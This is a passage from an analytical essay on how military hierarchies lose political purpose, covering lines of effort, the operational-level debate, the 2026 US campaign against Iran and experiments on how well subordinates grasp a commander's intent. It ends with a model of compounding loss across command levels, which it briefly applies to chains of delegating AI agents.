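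Another line of effort could make up the missing trust. Suppose engineers repair the town's water pipes, which adds 2 points of trust. If the effects simply add up, raids and repairs together give 4 for security and 3 for trust, and the brigade reaches its aim. However, it has used its engineers to fill a gap that patrols wouldn't have left.

But the effects may not add up. If soldiers broke down people's doors last week, those people may give them only half the credit for a new pipe. The repairs are then worth 1 point, trust stops at 2 and the aim fails, even though both lines did what their managers promised. *Simon on complexity* (2013) raises such non-linearity as a problem for the idea of near-decomposability. When the effect of one part depends on the state of another, nobody can work out the result by assessing each part alone and adding the answers.

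The brigade commander might try to fix this by scoring the security officer on trust as well. But fixed weights can mislead, as they did with the drone over the road. If he names security as the main effort and gives it three times the weight of trust, raids again score higher, 13 points to 12.

An instruction that matches the aim works better. Under it, the security officer must reach at least 3 on security and, among the actions that do so, choose the one that adds most to trust. To follow it, he has to know how his choices affect trust and how much trust the other lines can supply. Officers who work in isolation from the other lines are unlikely to know either.

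### Who can settle a conflict between lines

In Baghdad, General Chiarelli could overrule most of the managers of the lines of effort. He reorganised his headquarters to give each line equal weight, and an economic project could take priority over a combat operation if it did more for the campaign. He had much less power over the Iraqi police, who were under his operational control but belonged to a ministry, and the problem with the strike forces arose there.

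In national strategies, people outside any one commander's control do far more of the work. In 2014 the Obama administration organised its strategy against Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, into nine lines of effort. The Defense Department led two of them, denying the group a safe haven and building up partner forces. The State Department led support for effective government in Iraq, and the Treasury worked with it to disrupt the group's finances. The other five lines dealt with intelligence, the group's public image, foreign fighters, the protection of the United States and humanitarian aid.

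Two of these lines could conflict. Officers who want to retake a city quickly will want to help whichever Iraqi forces can fight soonest. If residents fear those forces, the forces may take the city within weeks, but the residents may then reject the government that sent them. That would advance the military line but make the diplomats' job harder. Neither secretary can give orders to the other, so if they disagree, the decision goes to the White House, which has many other decisions to make.

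The US National Defense Strategy of January 2026 also has lines of effort. Its four are to defend the US homeland, deter China in the Indo-Pacific, have allies carry more of the burden, and expand the defence industry. If these are causal paths, it should be possible to say which step comes next on each one and why. They look more like headings for priorities. The first two are US goals, and the other two are ways to supply the weapons and forces needed to achieve them.

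Headings are useful in a document that sets funding priorities, but the lines of effort under them are still linked. The homeland and the Pacific may both need the same air-defence missiles, and a battery that guards an American city can't also guard a base in Japan. Somebody still has to decide how much protection to give up in one place for the other. Readers can also mistake a heading for a theory of how to succeed. Bell and colleagues warn that staffs who don't define the problem early may create lines of effort "to address the wrong problems".

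### What the lines are good for

Still, a headquarters without lines might well have done worse in Baghdad. Chiarelli and Michaelis say that the army was extremely comfortable with combat and training, but less so with everything else. Once sewage and electricity had a line, someone had to find people and money for them. The division's engineers trained with the Texas cities of Austin and Killeen to learn how a city runs. Its chief engineer led a new team that connected the soldiers with aid groups and Iraqi officials. The division also got part of an $18.4 billion reconstruction fund moved from large projects, such as sewage treatment plants, to the pipes in people's streets.

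A chart of parallel lines can't by itself keep leaders from favoring some lines over others. Cody finds that in the first months, under pressure from the insurgents, the division's leaders put combat and security ahead of the civil lines. He still concludes that logical lines are the best method available for planning a counterinsurgency campaign.

Commanders can also coordinate the lines by naming a main effort, as NATO asks, and moving it as conditions change. The U.S. Army's manual describes how the main effort should shift when a force clears an area, holds it and then builds it up. By the building stage, services and government take priority over combat and the training of local forces. But as the raids showed, naming a main effort doesn't establish what work on that line must leave intact for the others, so the links between lines need separate attention. Kem's handbooks include a "crosswalk"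 for a campaign in northern Iraq, a chart that sets the lines against the operational objectives. A staff can use such a chart to spot an objective that depends on several lines before the managers of those lines start planning separately.

Simon's condition suggests another remedy: drawing the boundaries where the links are weakest. In a counterinsurgency, that may mean dividing the work by place instead of by kind. A raid, a broken sewer and a lost job on the same street affect the same families within days, but may hardly affect families across the city.

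The 2006 manual has an example, although the army doesn't use it to make this point. In the summer of 2005 the 3rd Armored Cavalry Regiment took the lead in Tal Afar, a northern Iraqi city that insurgents had used as a base. American and Iraqi troops built an eight-foot earth wall around the city so that all traffic had to pass through checkpoints. They fought the insurgents, recruited a more representative police force, and helped civilian agencies restore water, power and rubbish collection. Many families who had fled came back. The troops had, in effect, built one of Simon's walls and worked on security, policing and services together inside it.

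This example comes from one city, and the army is describing its own success. Walls also can't protect a district from everything. Insurgents cut Baghdad's electricity by attacking distribution points outside the city, and no district could have prevented that alone. In its manual, the army advises using lines of effort mainly at brigade level and above, where there are enough staff and resources to run them, and letting smaller units act on the conditions in their own areas. An officer who has to deal with the effects on both security and trust can then choose between a raid and a patrol.

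## Where is purpose lost between political leaders and theatre commanders?

A combatant commander oversees the military lines of effort in a region and answers to the president through the secretary of defense. The commander designs the campaign, which is work at the operational level of war. Some officers believe wars lose their political purpose at this step, and blame the operational level itself.

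### The case against the operational level

Kelly, a retired Australian brigadier, and Brennan make the case at length in *Alien* (2009), a monograph published by the US Army War College. They start with rulers who led their own armies. These rulers decided whether, where and for how long to fight, and could weigh the politics of each decision on the spot. When armies grew too large and spread too far for that, rulers sent commanders to run campaigns out of their sight, but still set each campaign's objectives, boundaries and resources. Soviet officers kept to this arrangement when they developed operational art after the First World War. To them, operational art meant arranging a sequence of battles within a campaign plan, which the supreme headquarters wrote with the political leadership.

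The US Army's 1982 manual moved campaigns down from strategy to a new operational level, which the army defined as "planning and conducting campaigns". Kelly and Brennan think the change raised few questions at first because the army was preparing for one war, the defence of Western Europe. The NATO governments had already agreed where to fight it and with what forces.

The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 then put the combatant commanders in charge of fighting wars. Their job had to be defined, and campaign planning became the definition. It also became the peak of the military profession and gave senior officers a domain of their own, in which they could treat a politician's involvement as interference.

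Kelly and Brennan argue that strategy shrank as a result. They borrow a definition of strategy as ends, ways and means, and insist that somebody has to weigh all three together. Suppose a president wants a breakaway province back. If his generals tell him that reconquest would take five years, he may settle for a treaty on trade and border crossings. But if the president only chooses the aim and the commander only plans for it, neither is likely to suggest the treaty. Kelly and Brennan call leaders in this position "strategic sponsors", who set objectives, supply the forces and wait for victory.

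Officers now expect a theatre commander to combine force with diplomacy and economic pressure, but diplomats and treasury officials take their orders from the capital. Kelly and Brennan would therefore return campaign design to the capital and leave field commanders to arrange the battles within each campaign.

Kelly and Brennan's main examples are the two wars against Iraq. In 1991 the coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and General Norman Schwarzkopf then negotiated the ceasefire, apparently without guidance from above. In 2003 the Americans had an excellent plan for removing Saddam Hussein, but Kelly and Brennan can't identify anyone whose job was to foresee that setting up a new government would require a second campaign.

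Kelly and Brennan contrast these wars with the Falklands War of 1982, in which Margaret Thatcher personally approved the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *Belgrano*. After days of bad news, her government also needed a victory to show the public, so it ordered an attack on Goose Green, which the land commander thought irrelevant. They argue that Britain could not have won without this kind of political involvement.

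Political involvement can also go wrong. In 1864 Abraham Lincoln had General Ulysses Grant put generals with useful political followings in charge of two supporting offensives, and both offensives failed. Kelly and Brennan argue persuasively that the Union could recover from two failed offensives but not from Lincoln losing that year's election.

Kelly and Brennan also present evidence that the trouble is older than the operational level. They quote a 1936 text from the army's staff school that calls politics and strategy "radically and fundamentally things apart", and a description of Vietnam as having become, by October 1967, three separate or loosely related struggles. The 1982 doctrine can't have caused either of these, though it may have made an old habit official. Kelly and Brennan nearly concede this when they describe the operational level as partly a product of how American officers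 already saw themselves.

The 2007 "surge" in Iraq is another difficulty for Kelly and Brennan's argument. President Bush overrode most of his advisers, sent more troops and chose the general who would lead them. Kelly and Brennan praise this as a return to the classic way of running a campaign, but the operational level was part of American doctrine throughout and didn't prevent Bush from intervening this way.

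### The defence, and proposals to redraw the levels

Milan Vego is one of the firmest defenders of the middle level. In *On Operational Art*, Vego (2017) argues that fighting alone can't connect tactics to strategy. Without someone to connect them, a war would be a series of random battles, with success measured only by which side was losing men faster. The operational commander avoids this by working backwards from the final objective to the intermediate ones.

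His examples include the battle for Leyte, in the Philippines, in October 1944, where Admiral William Halsey's Third Fleet was supposed to protect the Allied landing. Halsey took his carriers after a smaller Japanese carrier force and beat it, but left the San Bernardino Strait uncovered. A strong Japanese force attacked the American escort carriers off Samar and was close to defeating them when its admiral turned away. Halsey won his battle but nearly wrecked the operation it was meant to support. Nobody in Washington could have managed the fighting hour by hour.

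Vego agrees with Kelly and Brennan that a general should not choose the purpose of a war. He writes that strategy and policy should always dominate operational art. He faults the German campaign in North Africa in 1941–42 for breaking this rule, when Field Marshal Rommel's victories led Germany and Italy to expand their aims beyond their means. He also objects to the current American definition of operational art because it has field commanders develop strategies. He disagrees with Kelly and Brennan about who should design the campaign, which he would leave to the operational commander, within limits set from above.

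*Does the Operational Level Exist?*, Edwards's review of the debate, finds that the complexity of modern war made it necessary to connect political aims to the fighting, but that a separate operational level for doing so is largely a convention. For instance, the Allies coordinated enormous operations in the Second World War although, on one account, they had no distinct operational headquarters. Supporters of the level reply that it is most useful in coalitions, where the people who set the aim and many of those who fight belong to different nations.

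Others would remove the operational level altogether. In *The Operational Level Of War Does Not Exist*, William Owen argues that armies have always conducted operations without needing a third level of war. *It's Just Tactics* would drop the level from American joint doctrine but keep operational art as a skill. Kelly himself later argued that modern communications link the capital to the front so closely that nobody needs a connecting level once the fighting starts, according to a reply to him, *Where to for the Operational*. But even if a president can talk to a brigade commander by video, someone still has to work out which battles to fight and in what order.

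*Politics, Strategy and Tactics*, an article in an Australian army journal, contains a fuller proposal. It would replace the present levels with three: political, strategic and tactical. Political leaders would set the objective, the strategic level, which would be purely military, would design the campaign, and tactical forces would carry it out. Theatre commanders would remain but would not belong to any single level.

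One clear advantage of the proposal is that it treats setting the political objective as a separate job, which is easy to forget because American and Australian doctrine tend to fold politics into "strategic". However, the people designing the campaign would still be soldiers, one step away from the politicians, and they could become just as isolated as theatre commanders are said to be now. The US Army did the opposite in 2022 and added a level.

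LeFever (2020) argues in *Levels of Failure* that the three levels of war were designed to link tactics to military strategic objectives, and that people later extended them to the link with national policy, which the levels describe badly. If so, the model may be sound for the work between a theatre commander and a brigade but help little with the work between a president and a theatre commander.

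### The campaign against Iran

The aims and military objectives of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, are partly public. The United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the first hours. The next day, the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) listed four aims for the operation: to eliminate the nuclear threat, destroy the ballistic missile arsenal, degrade Iran's proxy networks (the armed groups it supports abroad) and cripple its navy.

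Other officials worded the aims differently, and Homeland Security News Wire's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War* quotes two of them. Within a week, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, spoke of degrading and destroying Iran's ability to project military power. Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed the air force, the navy, missile launching capability, and missile and drone factories as targets. President Trump had also urged Iranians to take over their government. Just Security's *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury* (2026) recounts that within days Vice President Vance was calling regime change "incidental".

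A ceasefire in April ended 40 days of fighting between the United States and Iran. On 8 April General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, named three military objectives and said that American forces had achieved them. According to Long War Journal's *How to assess America’s 40 days of war against Iran*, the objectives were to destroy Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its defence industry, so that it could not rebuild its ability to project power abroad.

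| Stated aim | Who stated it | Caine's objective beneath it |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the missile arsenal (Rubio: severely diminish its launching capability) | White House, Rubio | Missiles and drones |
| Cripple or destroy the navy | White House, Rubio | Navy |
| Destroy missile and drone factories | Rubio | Defence industry |
| End Iran's ability to project power abroad | Colby, Caine | All three together |
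| Destroy the air force | Rubio | None named |
| End the nuclear threat | White House | None named |
| Degrade the proxy networks | White House | None named |
| Change the government | Trump, inconsistently | None named |
| Open the Strait of Hormuz | The administration, after the war began | None named |

The military may still have had a plan where "None named" appears, because Caine's list of three objectives was a summary for a press conference. He also reported that American forces had destroyed more than 2,000 command posts, and they attacked air defences heavily, though neither target was on his list.

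The war continued after April. In mid-June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to stop the fighting and reopen the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the region's oil leaves the Persian Gulf. Within weeks Iran was attacking merchant ships there and the United States was striking back. On 10 July Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to more talks, as The Straits Times' *Trump* (2026) reported.

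By late November the United States was blockading Iranian ports and the two sides were still in conflict over the strait. The New Indian Express' *Iran rules out talks with US until its seven conditions are met* relays an Iranian claim that three oil tankers had hit mines there despite an American air escort. Iran's chief negotiator was refusing talks until Washington met his conditions. Shorouk News' *عراقجي* (26 November), however, quotes Iran's foreign minister as saying that Qatar and Pakistan were still mediating and that Tehran was studying their ideas.

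### Four kinds of gap

The distance between the aims in the table and the results comes from four different problems:

- an objective that the force did not fully meet
- objectives that the force met, but that were not enough for the aim
- an aim with no objective beneath it
- an aim that leaders changed after the planning

Missiles are the clearest case of an objective not fully met. Caine said that American forces had struck more than 450 missile storage sites and that over 80% of Iran's missile facilities were "gone". But he didn't say how many missiles were left, or distinguish destroyed sites from those damaged or buried. Reports at the time, citing American and Israeli officials, put the surviving share of the arsenal at between a third and more than half.

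In November, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 ballistic missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in World Israel News' *Iran has 2,500 ballistic missiles in arsenal, US intel believes* (2026). The agencies had low confidence in the figure, but Israeli officers also estimated more than 1,500. A separate Western estimate put Iran's production at about 50 a month, roughly half the rate before the war.

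Most of those missiles are probably not new. In the seven months between Caine's briefing and the estimates, Iran would have built about 350 missiles at 50 a month, or about 700 at its pre-war rate. Unless it bought missiles abroad, more than half the missiles in even the lowest estimate must have survived the bombing, some in tunnels that Iranians have since dug open. Building 50 new missiles a month is also hard to reconcile with the objective of leaving Iran unable to rebuild.

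Whether this counts as failure depends a good deal on whose wording of the objective is used. Rubio asked for a "severe diminishing" of Iran's ability to launch missiles, and daily launches fell drastically in the first week. The White House and Caine said "destroy", which was unrealistic from the start for the forces and strategies involved, according to Long War Journal's analysis.

The campaign against Iran's navy is a better example of success that wasn't enough. Caine reported that American forces had sunk 90% of Iran's regular fleet, including every major surface warship. Centrum.cz's *Trump tvrdí, že zničil íránskou armádu* cites a June analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, which also found that the bombing had destroyed almost the whole surface fleet. But Iran can threaten the strait without large warships, because its Revolutionary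 Guard, a force separate from the regular military, uses small boats, mines and drones. By Caine's own figures, half of the Guard's small attack boats survived. He also said that over 95% of the mines were gone, but that could still leave more than 200 if Iran began with the 5,000 that American intelligence had estimated in 2019.

Arguably, a "navy" objective should cover every boat and mine, which would make this one more objective not fully met. That is a fair reading of Caine, but it doesn't address the larger assumption behind the campaign. According to Just Security's article, the plan appears to have rested partly on the hope that damage to Iran's forces would lead to diplomatic concessions. Iran made few lasting concessions despite the damage.

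Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, made a similar criticism of the blockade in November, according to The National's *US and Iran could still reach deal, says Egyptian Foreign Minister* (2026). He said that the administration expected a weakened economy to force Iran to give in, and that this would fail as long as Iran could keep oil prices high. Sullivan belongs to the other party, but the completeness test was designed to catch the kind of flaw he describes.

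Caine's list has no objective for the nuclear aim, even though that aim was part of the official mission. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a report to Congress, gives the operation's purpose as dismantling Iran's security apparatus and ensuring that Iran never acquires nuclear weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, claimed in November that over 80% of Iran's nuclear industrial capacity was gone. But as of July, international inspectors could not verify how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, and a country that still has the uranium can rebuild the industry.

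The administration may have meant diplomats to deal with the uranium, since the June memorandum covered nuclear negotiations, or it may have relied on Israel, which wanted to eliminate the nuclear programme. Regime change is harder to explain this way. The bombing removed the supreme leader, but his son soon replaced him. Just Security's article points out that the plan had no ground force, and that changing a regime also requires a suitable successor government and a plan for what happens afterwards.

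Several aims also changed after the planning. The administration lowered its nuclear aim from ending Iran's capability to reaching an agreement that limits it. It added reopening the Strait of Hormuz, which was open when the bombing began. Regime change faded as an aim in March, but in November Trump said it would be a defeat for the United States if the regime were still in power at the end of his presidency, according to Panorama's *Iran, arsenale di missili ancora ingente*. Leaders are entitled to change their aims during a war, and Kelly and Brennan regard this as normal, but somebody then has to check whether the existing objectives still serve the new aim.

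The closure of the strait also partly reflects a gap in planning. "Keep the strait open" would have been an obvious objective to write down in February. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) cites two officials familiar with the early planning, who said the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait. They thought it could probably have prevented the closure by putting naval forces there from the outset. The American military had for decades regarded the strait as the key risk of a war with Iran.

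### What the administration and its critics can claim

The administration can reasonably argue that it achieved the narrower versions of its aims. Iran has far fewer ships and a weaker missile industry than it had in February, and its economy is under more strain. According to an October article in Homeland Security News Wire, the war had achieved much of what Colby and Rubio set as its goals, but it might have had the opposite of its intended effect on Iran's ability to project power. By then, 21 American service members and more than a thousand Iranian civilians had died. The Pentagon estimated the cost at $33.4 billion as of 29 June, excluding infrastructure repairs.

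Hegseth's claim of a "historic" military victory therefore has some basis, but Trump said in November that he wanted total victory, not 93%. If the commander-in-chief thinks the war is unfinished, his subordinates can only have won it by a different standard.

The critics tend to blame the outcome on a failure of strategy. Just Security's article faults the government for going to war without a settled political objective, and argues that commanders can't match means to ends that keep changing. Shuker and Milburn write that Washington pursued a list of targets while Iran had a theory of how to win, which was to survive and use the strait to raise the cost of the war. Vego had warned in 2017 that targeting was becoming a substitute for strategy.

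Both critiques date from July, just after the June memorandum collapsed, and because they were written with hindsight, they make events look simpler than they were. Shuker and Milburn describe Iran as dictating the terms of peace, but by November Iran was under blockade and was not setting peace terms. Iran may still come out ahead, but the record so far supports the criticism of American planning better than the claim of an Iranian victory.

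### The hierarchy or the people in it

The Iran case fits Kelly and Brennan's argument in one respect. On 8 April, while Iran was still holding up traffic through the strait, the country's senior officer announced that the force had achieved its objectives. He could say this because the objectives were military and did not cover the uranium or the strait.

But their argument also leads us to expect political leaders to set a goal and step back. Trump and his officials instead kept restating the goal, in versions that required different kinds of war. Adding or removing a level between the president and the theatre commander would not have settled which version the force was fighting for, or destroyed more missiles.

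The fault seems to lie more in how governments staff the hierarchy than in the hierarchy itself. The same levels were in place in 2003, when the planning for Iraq after Saddam failed, and in 2007, when Bush took charge of the campaign. Somebody near the president has to ask whether achieving the objectives would produce the aim, and ask again whenever the aim changes. That person needs to know what the forces can do and have enough standing for the president to listen. Kelly and Brennan write that political leaders are no longer students of war and need wise and candid advice. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a few cases that Kelly and Brennan chose for another purpose.

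The hierarchy still makes the mistake easier to miss, because each level can truthfully report success, as in the invented case of the militia and the strait. It also makes it easy for the president and the theatre commander to each assume that the other has thought about the politics.

Any conclusion about Iran has to be provisional because the plan is classified. Public sources don't include the president's written order, the end state he approved or the instructions to Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East. They also don't show how the United States and Israel divided the work. Speeches are weak evidence of these because officials are addressing voters, allies and Tehran at once, and a president may keep his aims vague so that he can declare victory when it suits him.

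The documents would matter most on the question of the strait. If Central Command's planners proposed keeping it open and the White House turned them down, the failure was the president's and his advisers', and a different set of levels would probably not have helped. If the planners treated the strait as a political matter outside their campaign, or if the headquarters above them didn't pass on their warning, Kelly and Brennan would have a much stronger case.

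## How much of a commander's purpose reaches subordinates?

The documents that would show what the White House told Central Command are secret. Researchers can study lower levels of command without waiting for archives, by collecting the orders that officers write on exercises or by giving a captain bad news and seeing what he decides. Since the early 1990s, a few have done this to find out whether the commander's intent, the short statement meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits, works.

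Suppose a division has to cross a river on Thursday. Its commander orders a brigade to secure the only bridge. The brigade commander has a battalion defend the near bank, and the battalion commander puts a company on a hill above the road. On Wednesday night the enemy goes round the hill on a farm track. A captain who knows only that he must hold the hill will probably stay on it, but if he also knows that the division needs the bridge on Thursday, he may well come down and defend it.

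### What commanders write, and what officers think matters

In *Mission Command*, Stewart (2009) describes how Gary Klein, an American researcher who studies decision-making, and his colleagues analyzed 35 intent statements from brigade and battalion exercises at the US Army's National Training Center. With the help of experienced officers, Klein identified seven kinds of information that an intent statement can contain, such as the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan and "anti-goals", the results a commander wants to avoid. He then split each statement into short blocks of text, each containing one idea, and sorted them by kind.

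Of the 35 statements, 34 described the desired outcome, but only 8 gave the higher-level goals the mission was meant to serve. More than a third of the content was about the plan, which Klein thought was a poor use of space because the rest of the order already covers it. If the orders for the bridge were typical of this sample, the captain would have had about a one in four chance of reading about Thursday in the intent statement.

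Klein's explanation was that no division or corps took part in the exercises, so brigade commanders had little to say about what their superiors wanted. An order can also state the higher goals outside the commander's own intent statement. *Commander's Intent Defined* sets out a Marine Corps format that puts the higher commander's intent in a separate paragraph near the start of the order. If the units in Klein's sample did something similar, their subordinates knew more about the higher goals than the intent statements suggest.

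Two surveys asked officers what matters in an intent statement. P. J. Murphy had 76 Australian army officers use a six-point scale to rate the importance of Klein's seven kinds of information and an eighth, the mission objective. J. J. Molloy and colleagues asked 103 British personnel, nearly all from the army, to list what an intent statement should contain and say how much each item mattered. Stewart matched up the results of the three studies, which took some guesswork because the British officers had made up their own categories.

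| Part of the intent statement | Rank by use in US statements (Klein) | Rank by Australian ratings (Murphy) | Rank by British ratings (Molloy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission objective | 1 (combined with outcome) | 1 | 2 |
| Desired outcome | 1 (combined with objective) | 2 | 1 |
| Sequence of the plan | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Purpose, or higher-level goals | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Anti-goals | 8 | 8 | Not mentioned |

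The purpose comes much lower in the American column, but Klein counted what commanders wrote, while Murphy and Molloy asked officers for their opinions. American officers might also rate the purpose highly in a survey, and British officers might also leave it out when they are tired and writing orders at night. Stewart accepts that firm conclusions would require repeating each study in the other countries.

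Firth (2003), a British major studying at the US Army's staff college, makes a fairer comparison in *United in Fact?* because he gave officers from both countries the same questions. He asked 30 American and 30 British officers which mattered most to them as commanders: their designated task, their designated purpose, or the intent they had received from above. More than 80% of the British officers chose the intent, and none chose the task. About 40% of the Americans chose the intent, and the rest split roughly evenly between the task and the purpose.

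That difference is probably not due to luck. If about nine of the 60 officers chose the task and nationality made no difference, the chance that all nine would be American is about one in a thousand. The answers are harder to interpret, because a statement of intent normally includes the purpose, so the two options overlap. About 70% of the Americans chose one or the other. Still, more than a third of the Americans told Firth that a commander may change the main effort only on specific, detailed instructions from his senior commander. Under their manual, the local commander could change it, so some officers seem to have thought they had less freedom than they did.

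### Shattuck's experiment

None of these researchers tested whether subordinates could use an intent statement once they had one. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, did. He reports the experiment in *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (2000). It had four steps:

1. Four battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. Each had a week to write an order for his own battalion, including a statement of intent.
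2. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander.
3. An investigator read the orders and wrote two reports of a changed situation for each battalion. In one, the companies could no longer carry out their specific mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's higher objectives. In the other, they had finished their mission easily and had to decide what to do next.
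4. Each battalion commander said how he expected his company commanders to respond. The company commanders then gave their responses, and he judged them against his own.

Shattuck and Woods's *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (2000) compares this arrangement with air traffic control and nuclear power stations. In each, a distant supervisor provides a plan that can't cover everything, and the people on the spot have to adapt it to what they believe the supervisor wants.

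Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses (53%) matched their intent. Shattuck doubted six of these matches. In three, the company commander had misread the information and reached the expected answer by accident. In the other three, the decision differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

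| What counts as success | Episodes out of 32 |
|---|---|
| The battalion commander called the response a match | 17 |
| He called it a match, and the captain did not get there by accident | 14 |
| As above, and the decision was substantially the expected one | 11 |

The lowest of these figures is 34%, and all of them are rough. Even if the 32 episodes had been independent, 17 matches would be compatible with a true rate between about 36% and 69%. The episodes came from only 16 captains in four battalions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

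The battalion commanders also knew that the research was about intent, while the company commanders thought they were practising writing orders. The battalion commanders therefore probably took more trouble than usual over their statements of intent. Shattuck judged that these statements contained enough information to deal with both reports.

The company commanders who matched referred specifically to the intent statement and to procedures in the battalion order. Those who didn't match generally didn't mention the intent. But some of their mistakes had other causes. One captain moved his company when there wasn't time, so the enemy would have hit it in the flank on the way. A few wouldn't act until they had more information. Others kept to their assigned mission even though an event elsewhere on the battlefield threatened the larger goals, as our captain does if he stays on his hill. Sometimes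 the two commanders disagreed about what a doctrinal term such as "delay" meant.

A captain can fully understand the commander's purpose and still misjudge how long a move will take. Shattuck doesn't report how many of the mismatches he counted came from errors like this and how many came from misunderstanding the purpose.

### One right answer or many?

Stewart, a scientist at Canada's defence research agency, thinks the experiment tested the wrong thing. The battalion commanders apparently judged whether a response matched the course of action they had in mind, rather than whether it fell within the broad limits of their intent. A response could differ from that course of action and still fall within those limits.

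Suppose our battalion commander expects the captain to bring his whole company down to the bridge, but the captain leaves one platoon on the hill and blocks the farm track with the other two. Shattuck's method would record a mismatch, even though the bridge is safe either way.

Stewart borrows a distinction from David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two American writers on command. They class the US Army as "problem-solving", meaning that a superior tells subordinates a good deal about how to reach the objective and expects a particular solution. They class the British Army as "problem-bounding", meaning that the superior sets limits and accepts any solution inside them. Stewart suspects that Shattuck's design reflected the American approach, and he predicts that more of the captains would have passed in a problem-bounding army.

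The three responses "along the right lines" support him. In those cases the battalion commanders were content with a different decision, but Shattuck used a stricter standard and did not count them as matches. If every response that a battalion commander called a match also served his intent, at least 53% of the responses did so. The true figure could be much higher, because nobody asked the commanders whether the other 15 would have been acceptable. It can't have been 100%, because a company that the enemy catches in the flank doesn't serve any commander's intent.

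But Stewart's test may be too easy when units depend on one another. Suppose a second company is on the next hill, and each captain decides to defend the bridge, assuming the other will stay to watch the road. Each decision is within the intent, but together they leave the road open. The captains would have had a better chance of predicting each other if both had tried to do what the battalion commander would have done. Stewart grants that Shattuck's approach helps coordination, though it somewhat limits subordinates' creativity. In Shattuck's experiment, the successful captains also recognised that they had to coordinate with their neighbours before acting.

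Armies run into trouble when a superior and a subordinate make different assumptions about how much guidance the superior should give. General Wesley Clark, the American who commanded NATO's forces during the Kosovo campaign, thought that different command styles contributed to his public disagreement with the British general Michael Jackson. Clark wrote that British field commanders get a mission without continuing, detailed guidance, and that Americans aspire to the same model but seldom achieve it.

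Geoffrey Hone, Ian Whitworth and Andy Farmilo have proposed a test that would answer most of Stewart's objection. A senior commander reads the orders that officers one or two levels below have written and answers the question, "Do these orders use the available forces to best serve my intent?" Nobody has to guess the commander's preferred plan. But "best" is a stricter standard than "acceptable", and the method was untested when they published it in 2007.

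### Later experiments

Stewart reviewed Hone's proposal and several experiments in a chapter of *Command Intent* (2008), edited by Stouffer and Farley. In one experiment, Murphy gave Australian brigade commanders and their subordinates one-sentence scenarios and had them separately rank four possible reactions to each. In one scenario, three subordinate commanders largely agreed with one another but not with their superior. The sample was too small for formal analysis, but the case matters because each of those officers could have checked his understanding with the other two and wrongly concluded that it matched their superior's.

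Andrew Leggatt ran a larger test during a multinational exercise whose headquarters was spread over several countries. More than 100 participants marked statements about what the commander wanted as true or false. The commander, an American major general, had helped to write the statements. Philip Farrell, who analysed data from the same exercise, put the participants' accuracy at 70%.

A participant who guessed every answer would get about half right if true and false statements were equally common. On the simplest model of guessing, people would get 70% right if they knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7). They may have known even less of the commander's wider intent. Farrell reported a general view that the statements didn't probe far enough into implicit intent, the part a commander leaves unsaid because he assumes everyone knows it, such as "don't blow up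 the bridge" for those on the river.

The teams closest to the commander in the organisation did better, mainly because they were better at rejecting false statements. Participants from non-English-speaking countries did worse but were no less confident, so they may not have realised they had misunderstood.

In an experiment with American and Singaporean teams, those with basic command tools understood the commander's intent better than those with a more sophisticated set, the opposite of what Jeffrey Thomas and colleagues had expected. In a later multinational exercise, observers judged that a headquarters in one place understood its orders better than a dispersed one at five of six points, and that both improved as the exercise went on.

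### Loss over many levels

Shattuck studied a single step, from battalion to company. An order from a corps commander to a squad leader passes down six steps, and some of the purpose may disappear at each.

The simplest model assumes that every level preserves the same share of the purpose it receives. Call the share it loses ε, so the share it preserves is 1 − ε. After two levels, (1 − ε) × (1 − ε) remains, and after k levels (1 − ε)^k. The share lost is therefore

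1 − (1 − ε)^k.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use this formula for chains of AI agents that delegate work to one another. They assume each agent loses 3%, so the loss is 14.1% after five agents and 26.3% after ten. The result depends heavily on the 3%, which nobody measured.

| Loss at each level (ε) | Lost after 5 levels | Lost after 10 levels |
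|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| 3% | 14.1% | 26.3% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% |

The idea of control loss comes from the economics of firms, where it means the share of a superior's purpose that the levels below fail to carry out. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used it to explain why firms don't grow without limit. A larger firm needs more levels of managers, and at some point the loss of control outweighs the gains from size.

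Calvo and Wellisz (1978) replied that loss of control may limit a firm's size if employees know when they are being monitored, but that the number of levels sets no limit if they can't tell. This makes sense if the problem is laziness, since a worker who never knows when the foreman is looking has a reason to work all day. Surprise monitoring helps less with misunderstanding. An inspector would catch our captain if he were asleep, but if the captain were diligently defending the wrong thing, the inspection would help only if the inspector knew about Thursday and told him.

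van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, are more pessimistic than Williamson. His model is static, and they let the quality of communication between levels change over time. On the strength of a simulation, they conjecture that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable for good, even if its environment never changes. But a simulation can't settle how quickly a real army would reach that point, or whether it would.

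It is tempting to replace the assumed 3% with Shattuck's results. If 53% of purpose survived each level, 96% would be gone after five levels. At 34%, it would be 99.5%. An army that lost so much would hardly be able to move its lorries to the right town, so something must be wrong with the calculation. There are several problems:

- Shattuck counted decisions, and a decision either matched or didn't. A mismatch doesn't mean that the captain had lost the whole purpose, and a match doesn't mean that he had kept all of it.
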